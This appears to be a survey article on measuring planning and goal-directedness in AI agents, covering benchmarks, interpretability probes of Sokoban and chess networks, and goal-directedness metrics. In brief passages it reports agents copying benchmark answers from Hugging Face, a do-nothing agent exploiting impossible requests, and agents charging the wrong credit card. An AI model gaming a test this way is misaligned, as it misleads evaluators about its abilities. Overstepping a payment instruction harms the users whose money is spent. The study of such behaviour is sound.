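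Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the step-by-step episodes on solvable tasks. The agents had looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to look when unsure. Failing to look can't fully explain the impossible actions, because a model that plans in advance doesn't get to look at all. The researchers suspect that the agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews each proposed action, left impossible actions about as common and raised the share of episodes that ran out of calls from 0.6% to 15%.

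The unsolvable tasks are small modifications of solvable ones. One requires a circular tower, and another removes the only truck in the destination city. An agent passes only by declaring that no plan exists, so the do-nothing agent that exploited impossible requests in τ-bench would score zero here. The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Twenty-two of these successes came when the models planned in advance, and 13 of those were on a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick anything up.

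A program that always answered "unsolvable" would recognise all ten, so the figure should be read alongside the rate of false alarms. The models wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 episodes. They almost always wrote or started a plan, so they evidently weren't weighing whether each task could be solved and erring slightly towards optimism. A system that had worked out where its actions led would have noticed more often when none of them led to the goal.

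The study is small, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. With 40 solvable tasks, two prompting strategies had to differ by at least 25 percentage points for the difference to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no pair did. The researchers also left out models trained for long reasoning, which have since changed most, because the prompting strategies were designed for models without that training.

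### Problems with scrambled names

Language models are trained on a lot of text about stacking blocks, so a model might solve Blocksworld by recalling similar solutions or by relying on the usual meanings of words like "stack". Researchers test for this with Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes all the names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". The new names should lower the performance of an agent that depends on familiar words, but they make no difference to a program that searches through the consequences of actions.

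Early language models did very badly on such problems, and for several years this was the standard evidence that they couldn't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, validated every plan, and gave conventional planning programs half an hour per task. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

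| System | Normal names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 succeeds 20 times with the original names and never when they are scrambled, as we'd expect if it relied on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses only 14 of its 245 successes when the names are scrambled, but it writes much more reasoning, so the original names reduced the reasoning it needed.

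Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain from its structure even after renaming, for example identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with every word replaced. It did this consistently in four of the domains and never in the other four. Renaming led it to solve seven fewer tasks in each group, down from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If recognition were raising its score, we'd expect a smaller drop in the recognised domains.

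Some models now score close to the maximum on PlanBench, an older benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without help from a planning program, scored between 97% and 99% on four of PlanBench's problem sets, including 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld. These scores are less impressive than they sound because PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small. According to Corrêa and colleagues, those problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while their own have up to 477 blocks and can need more than a thousand steps.

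GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% on the same Mystery Blocksworld problems. It averaged 28% over the four sets, compared with 77% for the smaller GPT-5-mini, so I'd check whether the model's setup caused the low scores before concluding anything about its ability.

The grading is also less reliable than validation. A language model compared each plan with a reference solution. Such a judge can reject a valid plan, because most problems have more than one, or accept a plan with an impossible step.

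A valid plan hundreds of steps long is strong evidence that the model tracked the effects of its actions, or followed a rule that made tracking easy, but weaker evidence that it compared alternatives. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often followed the simple rule described earlier, which puts every block on the table before building any towers.

How much credit the model deserves depends on how it got the rule. It didn't need to work out any consequences if it recognised Blocksworld and recalled the usual rule, but to derive the rule from a list of meaningless action names, it must have worked out what those actions do, at least once and in general terms. Success in the unrecognised domains is better evidence that the model derived its rules, though one of these domains, Spanner, is largely repetition of one pattern, and Gemini solved nearly all of it. Most such rules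 would fail if the test required the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the shortest plan is required.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

An agent with a good plan can also fail by making a mistake while carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests execution separately from planning by supplying the plan. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, and each turn lists words whose values it must look up and add to a running total. If "apple" is 4 and "river" is −7, a turn that lists both lowers the total by 3. The task requires no outside knowledge or decisions. The experimenters control its length through the number of turns and the number of words per turn, so 50 turns of four words make 200 steps.

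Small error rates compound quickly over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. The model does no planning in either case, but on an ordinary benchmark the increase from 37% to 90% would look like a breakthrough in planning.

The same reasoning applies to failures. Before blaming an agent's planning, researchers can give the agent a correct plan and see whether it still fails. (The goal-directedness score of Everitt and colleagues, explained in a later section, rests on a similar comparison.) Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found an impossible action in 89% of the failed plans they collected, and in some of those the model may have had a sound idea but lost track of one block.

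Web agents are harder to analyse in this way because nobody has a full formal model of a website. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) instead compares agents' paths with 794 human solutions to tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. An agent that chose one action at a time followed the human paths more closely and succeeded on 38% of tasks. An agent that wrote a full plan in advance did better on some technical measures, such as picking the right element on the page, which it did with 89% accuracy. A success rate alone would not show these differences, and an agent that found four of the five reviews it was asked for would simply count as having failed.

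Shahnovsky and Dror compare the step-by-step agent to breadth-first search, which examines all the nearest options before going deeper. The comparison seems too generous, because breadth-first search keeps the options it hasn't tried yet, while this agent picks one and discards the rest.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Language-model agents often behave differently from one run to the next. An agent with a 20% success rate might solve a fifth of the tasks every time, or solve every task a fifth of the time. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, separate these cases by running each task several times:

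success rate = share of tasks solved at least once × consistency on those tasks

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each, solves one of them twice and never solves the others. It has solved 1/3 of the tasks at least once, with a consistency of 2/5 on the task it solved, so its overall success rate is 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15, or 13.3%.

They applied this to 158 hard WebArena tasks, with one model writing a plan and the same model or another carrying it out. The table shows three of their configurations, and its last column is the product of the other two.

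| Who plans and who acts | Solved at least once | Consistency | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini lists subgoals, Gemini 2.5 Flash acts | 10.7% | 47% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a narrative plan and acts | 7.6% | 73% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash makes a new plan at every step | 9.5% | 39% | 3.7% |

The configuration in the top row solved the most tasks at least once, and the paper calls it the strongest overall. The configuration in the second row has a slightly higher success rate because it is more reliable at solving the same task again.

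The share of tasks an agent solves at least once and its consistency on those tasks both depend on the number of runs. More runs give the agent more chances to solve each task. With five runs, consistency can't fall below 20%, because it counts only tasks the agent solved at least once. An agent with a 10% chance of solving any task on each run would solve about 41% of tasks at least once in five runs, with an apparent consistency of 24%.

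Zambrano and colleagues also conclude that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, though the evidence for this is weaker. They called a task hard if an agent without a separate plan failed it in all 25 attempts. Together, the planning agents solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks. But an agent with a 1% chance of solving a task would fail 25 attempts in a row 78% of the time, so the hard set probably includes tasks the agent could occasionally solve without a plan. The 39 planning configurations made a total of 195 attempts at each task. At a 1% chance per attempt, they would have an 86% chance of solving it at least once. Some of the 45 successes may therefore have happened without any help from the plans. Giving the agent without a plan another 195 attempts at each hard task would show how many.

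### Games without instructions

Planning problems in formal notation include the rules and the goal, but the model is given neither in ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that *Sensi* failed to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

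The designers guarded against several easy routes to success. They ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it beat no level after the introductory one. They also treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. According to *Schema* (2026), only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for official testing and 55 for competitions.

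The score also takes account of how many actions the agent used. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that completed every level in twice as many actions as the human baseline would have a success rate of 100% and a score of 25%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. This favours agents that work out what an action will do, or guess well because they have seen many similar games, over agents that try actions to see what happens.

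In March 2026, the best model scored 0.37% on the benchmark. By November, the benchmark was essentially solved in at least one of the two ways of running it. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

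| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the same games in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, and at least 96.7% in the adapted one, even at the lowest settings for reasoning effort. Much of the gap seems to come from how much information the model keeps between moves, so a low standard score could be mistaken for an inability to plan.

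Before these results, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test models fairly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI replied that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize defended a common setup as the only fair way to compare companies. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions, and ARC Prize now reports both scores.

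The action counts are the best evidence that GPT-6 Astra planned. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. An agent that found solutions by trial and error would be very unlikely to use so few. Its notes also contain ordered sequences of moves, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games and checked their predictions against what happened. This is planning in the full sense, but the model and its tools achieve it together, since the program does the searching.

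The main reason to doubt high scores is that a model may already be familiar with the kind of test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it. The technical report describes the same problem with the earlier, non-interactive ARC tests, whose colour code Gemini 3 used in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it.

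Hand-written help can mislead in a similar way. With a setup that researchers built for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize points out that even a perfect score covers only games with fixed rules, no randomness and a definite way to win.

### Cheaper baselines and what the logs contain

Developers often credit an agent's success to the components around the model, such as a planner, a critic or a search over possible continuations. These components usually call the model many times, and repeated attempts alone raise the success rate if a validator can pick out a good one. Attempts at the same problem tend to fail in the same way, so the gain is usually smaller than it would be for independent attempts. Still, an agent that costs ten times as much to run as a single attempt should at least outperform the model alone given ten attempts.

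Many elaborate agent methods do not outperform simpler ones. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in *AI Agents That Matter* that simple strategies based on repeated model calls could outperform complex agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at much lower cost. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, which has the model propose several continuations, rate them and keep the best. It used about 22 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for) as simply asking for a plan, and it lowered the success rate of three of the four models. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition that performed best with all its extra components switched off.

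Accounting for cost also changes how models compare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 runs in total. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the small model o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons, so a model that reasons longer doesn't necessarily plan better.

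The researchers also used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks for behaviour that the scores did not show. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and copied the answers. Finding the answers takes several sensible steps in the right order, so an agent that does it may well be planning, though not on the task the benchmark was meant to set. On the airline tasks from τ-bench, some agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also found from the logs that one agent design for those tasks had been leaking test data, and they threw out its results.

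Logs can also reveal hidden competence. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are instructed not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but left the answer blank because it wasn't sure that the information was enough.

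## Evidence of a plan inside the network

Agents with identical logs may have chosen their actions in different ways. Besides testing an agent by changing a reward or a route, researchers with access to its network can look for a plan in the activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Future moves found there show planning only if the agent uses them and the network worked them out from what the agent's actions would lead to.

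### A Sokoban agent that does better if it waits

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The board is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

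The researchers trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning, without building in a world model or a search procedure. The network has three layers, runs through them three times for each move, and carries a memory from one pass to the next. It solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

Earlier work had found that networks of this design do better if they have to stand still before they start. This agent also solved more levels when the researchers made it wait for up to five steps, both on a set of 1,000 medium levels and on a set of 1,000 hard ones. Two networks with different arrangements of layers and passes solved an extra 5.3% and 0.8% of medium levels after waiting five steps.

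Nothing on the board changes while the agent waits, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. An agent that looked up a stored move for each position would not improve by waiting. But extra time could help any slow computation, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the agent plans.

Better evidence comes from 200 hand-made levels in which one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent failed all 200 levels when it started immediately and solved the vast majority when it had time to wait before starting, whereas a rule that always took the immediate point would fail in both cases.

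### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent represents its plan square by square. They labelled every square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if that didn't happen again in the episode. A similar set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict each square's label from only the 32 activations that one layer stores for that square. With five possible labels, each probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

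"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could usually be right without predicting a single push. The researchers therefore scored each label separately, using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The table gives the averages over the five labels for the middle layer, alongside results for probes that were given the contents of the board instead of the activations.

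| What the probe sees | Box pushes | Agent's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Board, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Widening the input doubles the scores of probes given the board but barely raises the scores of probes given the network's activations. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

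Applying the probes after every pass showed how plans developed. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the plan was at first to push a box along a short route down a corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and left the agent unable to get behind it. After a few more passes, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. Across 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans also became more accurate while the agent waited. Revisions like the one in the corridor are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the probe scores because they come from individual examples on hand-made levels.

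A probe can also find information that the agent doesn't use. This network estimates its future reward as well as choosing moves, and the estimate matters only during training. Predicting where the boxes will go would improve that estimate, so the network could contain these predictions without using them to choose moves. Researchers can rule this out with an intervention, in which they change the information and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

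Bush and colleagues built 400 levels that offered the agent a short and a long route, 200 for walking to the boxes and 200 for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

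| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, so the gap in success rate between the two kinds of vector matters more than the success rate itself. The gap is about 25 percentage points for boxes in layer 1 and at least 40 points everywhere else. Similar edits let the agent solve levels with the blocked corridor without waiting.

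The edits show that the agent uses the information, but not how it got that information. The replaying agent from the first section doesn't plan, but it has to keep count of which stored move comes next, and changing that count would change its moves.

### How a Sokoban network extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered another Sokoban network and found some of the missing evidence that a network works out where its actions lead. Certain channels in the network's memory each represent a direction and hold a number for every square. A high number means that a box on that square will go in that direction. The weights between these channels encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. The next section covers a theorem by which a world model can be inferred from behaviour alone.

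The weights extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, much as Bush and colleagues had seen with probes. Negative values can travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, allowing a different path to replace it. The account is incomplete, but it describes a mechanism that predicts the effects of pushes and drops paths that don't work, which is close to the definition of planning.

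An earlier study by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that affects the agent's behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute, and the researchers showed that training encourages this. The incentive is clear in the version of the game that Bush and colleagues used, where the agent loses 0.01 points per step and gains 10 for finishing a level. A benchmark that measured efficiency would score the pacing as poor planning.

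### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban networks can improve a plan over several steps, but the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, has to choose a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The engine normally combines this network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network alone still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

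The researchers used chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its activations for one square into the run on the original position, and measured how much less likely the winning move became.

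At layer 10, copying the square of the follow-up move (h4 in this example) lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the altered square and the square of the immediate move, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

The paper also found a component that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in this component to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

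The evidence covers only some positions. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 (2.5%) that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, because simple rules were less likely to solve them. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that a chess network looks ahead. In puzzles with two roughly equal options, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The component that carries information back from the follow-up move mattered much more when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved than in other positions. Cruz concludes that the results can't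 settle whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated patterns.

The network may also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would rank highest after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked highest at some layer but the network finally chose another. The tests from the earlier chess study showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working.

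In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted one layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. That is probably part of the explanation, but in a more general set of puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may come from bolder play, which suits puzzles.

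### A language model's blurred map

Language models are harder to study in this way because they can also plan in the text they write before acting. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes fetched useless keys, on grids with only walls and a goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to mazes without loops. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, and the researchers compared each move with the moves on a shortest route.

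The model's accuracy fell as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model using a simple rule tied to a direction, such as "go right first".

The researchers then trained a probe to identify the contents of each square from activations in a middle layer, just before the model began to reason. The probe was right for about 70% of squares, but it labelled too many as the goal. In figures Arghal and colleagues presented at a conference, on 15 × 15 grids it labelled the goal's true square as the goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares with that label were correct. It therefore labelled about 12 squares per grid as the goal. Its single best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

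The researchers tested whether the model's moves fitted this map by working out the shortest routes on it, using the best guesses for both positions. The last column of the table gives the share of moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map.

| Grids | Right on the real grid | Right on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
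| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Mazes without loops, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the matches are probably coincidence, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, and a small shift in the goal's position can make a wrong move correct. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every size, so the model may have had better information than the probe could recover.

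The researchers also tried to decode the next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, their decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. After reasoning, its accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but its accuracy on sequences of five or more moves fell. They suggest that reasoning shifts the activations towards the next action. The model may also have less need to store a longer plan once it has written one down.

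Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. A decoder could easily beat this baseline by choosing a direction and repeating it, because routes often continue in a straight line.

Interventions gave much weaker evidence than in Sokoban. The researchers moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became best, then copied activations from that run into the original run. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying them at all layers always changed it, but that replaces so much of the computation that it is almost like showing the model the other grid. The study therefore shows that the activations contain a rough map and some information about future moves, but not that this decoded information guides the model's actions.

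### When researchers find no plan

The model may still use its map despite the 456 unsuccessful edits. The information could be spread across several layers, so that changing one leaves enough of it in the others. The choice of probe also matters, since a simpler one, limited to weighted sums of the activations, identified at most 39% of the squares in GPT-OSS-20B's grids.

Bush and colleagues had a similar result in Sokoban when they looked for the plan in a different form. They tried to read the agent's next ten actions as a list. Their probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input. If they had stopped there, they would have missed the plan that the agent marks on the squares. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found an accurate street map in a taxi model that had seemed to lack one.

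A more powerful probe may detect more of a plan, but it may also compute the plan itself. In a game without randomness, the board and the policy determine everything the agent will do, so a large enough probe could learn to compute future moves from a record of the current board. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by varying the size of their probe. The largest didn't consistently outperform the smaller ones, which suggests that it wasn't computing the plan itself.

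A full account of how a network chooses its actions would avoid these problems, but none of these studies provides one, even for networks that play a single game. Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only part of their Sokoban network, and Jenner and colleagues don't describe precisely how the chess network looks ahead. Sandmann and colleagues can't say exactly how that network implements its preference for safe play.

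## Measures of goal-directedness and what success across many goals proves

Without a full account of how a network works, researchers must learn more from its behaviour. They can compare the agent's success with a more informative benchmark than a 100% success rate, such as what the agent could have achieved given its abilities. They can also test it on many goals in the same environment, because a policy that does well on enough of them must contain information about where actions lead.

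### Using the abilities it has

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully an agent uses its abilities by comparing its return (its total reward) with two other returns:

GD = (agent's return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

All three returns are averages. The measure is the normalised score from the section on baselines, but it replaces the human player's return with the best return the agent's own abilities allow. An agent that achieves that return scores 1.

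Nobody can observe what an agent would have done with full use of its abilities, so the researchers estimate it from subtasks. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. There are three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The procedure is as follows:

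1. Give the model only the subtask of estimating one block's height, many times, and record its errors.
2. Take a set of blocks from the full task and add one of the recorded errors to each true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and record the true height of that tower. The model would have built this tower if it had estimated heights as well as it did in the subtask.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record the height of that tower too.
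5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and compare the averages with the towers that the model really built.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm tall. The best tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages (18 + 17 + 15)/3 = 16.67 cm. The hard part is telling the 8 cm block from the 7 cm one. With one reading of each, an agent gets them the wrong way round about 17% of the time. With four readings of each, it does so only 3% of the time. (We ignore the tiny chance that the 10 cm block seems the shortest.)

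| Readings per block in the subtask | Readings per block in the full task | Average tower | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 17.97 cm | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 17.83 cm | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 17.83 cm | 1.00 |

The agents in the last two rows build equally good towers, but only the agent in the middle row could have done better. That agent scores (17.83 − 16.67)/(17.97 − 16.67) = 0.89. An agent that took one reading in the subtask and four in the full task would score 1.12, which would suggest that the subtask had underestimated its ability.

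Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Besides the tower task, they asked the models to divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers. In a harder version, the models also had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or interrupted them with text from Wikipedia. The last task combined this harder version with the noisy measurements.

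Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them.

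Models can also do worse just because a conversation is long. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

The scores differed from ordinary task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a prescribed pair of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results without closing the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score depends partly on the model. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about current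 systems.

To use this measure, researchers need to know which subtasks make up a task, and the agent needs to know how to combine them. An agent that measured perfectly but didn't realise it should measure before building would look unmotivated when its real problem was planning. Based on the logs, this seems to have been rare in these experiments. An agent that makes little effort on the subtasks as well as on the full task will score too high. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, for example if developers trained the model to keep its answers short.

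Even a perfect score isn't evidence of planning, because a program that always followed the heuristic "measure every block four times and stack the two tallest" would score 1.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a given goal.

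To get predictions from a goal, they assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, to a degree set by a number β:

π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s for that goal, if the agent goes on choosing in the same way. With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent almost always takes the best action. Among all policies that are equally successful at the goal, this one is the most random, so it builds in no other assumptions about the agent. MEG uses whichever β fits best:

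MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A)]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and A is the number of available actions. For example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has a log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

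MEG is an average log likelihood ratio, like the ratios in the section on discriminating trials. Ten moves by the first mouse typically multiply the odds of cheese-seeking over random movement by about 7, while ten moves by the second multiply them by 1,024.

However, the comparison is only with random movement, not with a heuristic. On the original key-and-door grid, the searching, nearest-object and replaying agents make the same ten moves. If the goal is to exit within ten steps, no other sequence works, so all three get the maximum score of 10 × ln 4 = 13.9.

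Unlike a success rate, MEG is lower when the goal is easier. MacDermott and colleagues showed this on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated MEG for the best policy at each size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
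| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores for the true goal mostly fell as the goal became easier, because more policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The last column shows scores from an algorithm that searches for the goal that best predicts the agent's moves. These scores stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the true one. The search can miss the best fit, which probably explains why its score in the first row is below 37.8.

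MEG requires researchers to run policies in the environment and to choose in advance which goals the agent might have. If they count the agent's own actions as a possible goal, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If they leave out the goal the agent is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. MEG also gives the same score for pursuing a goal and for avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always approaches it.

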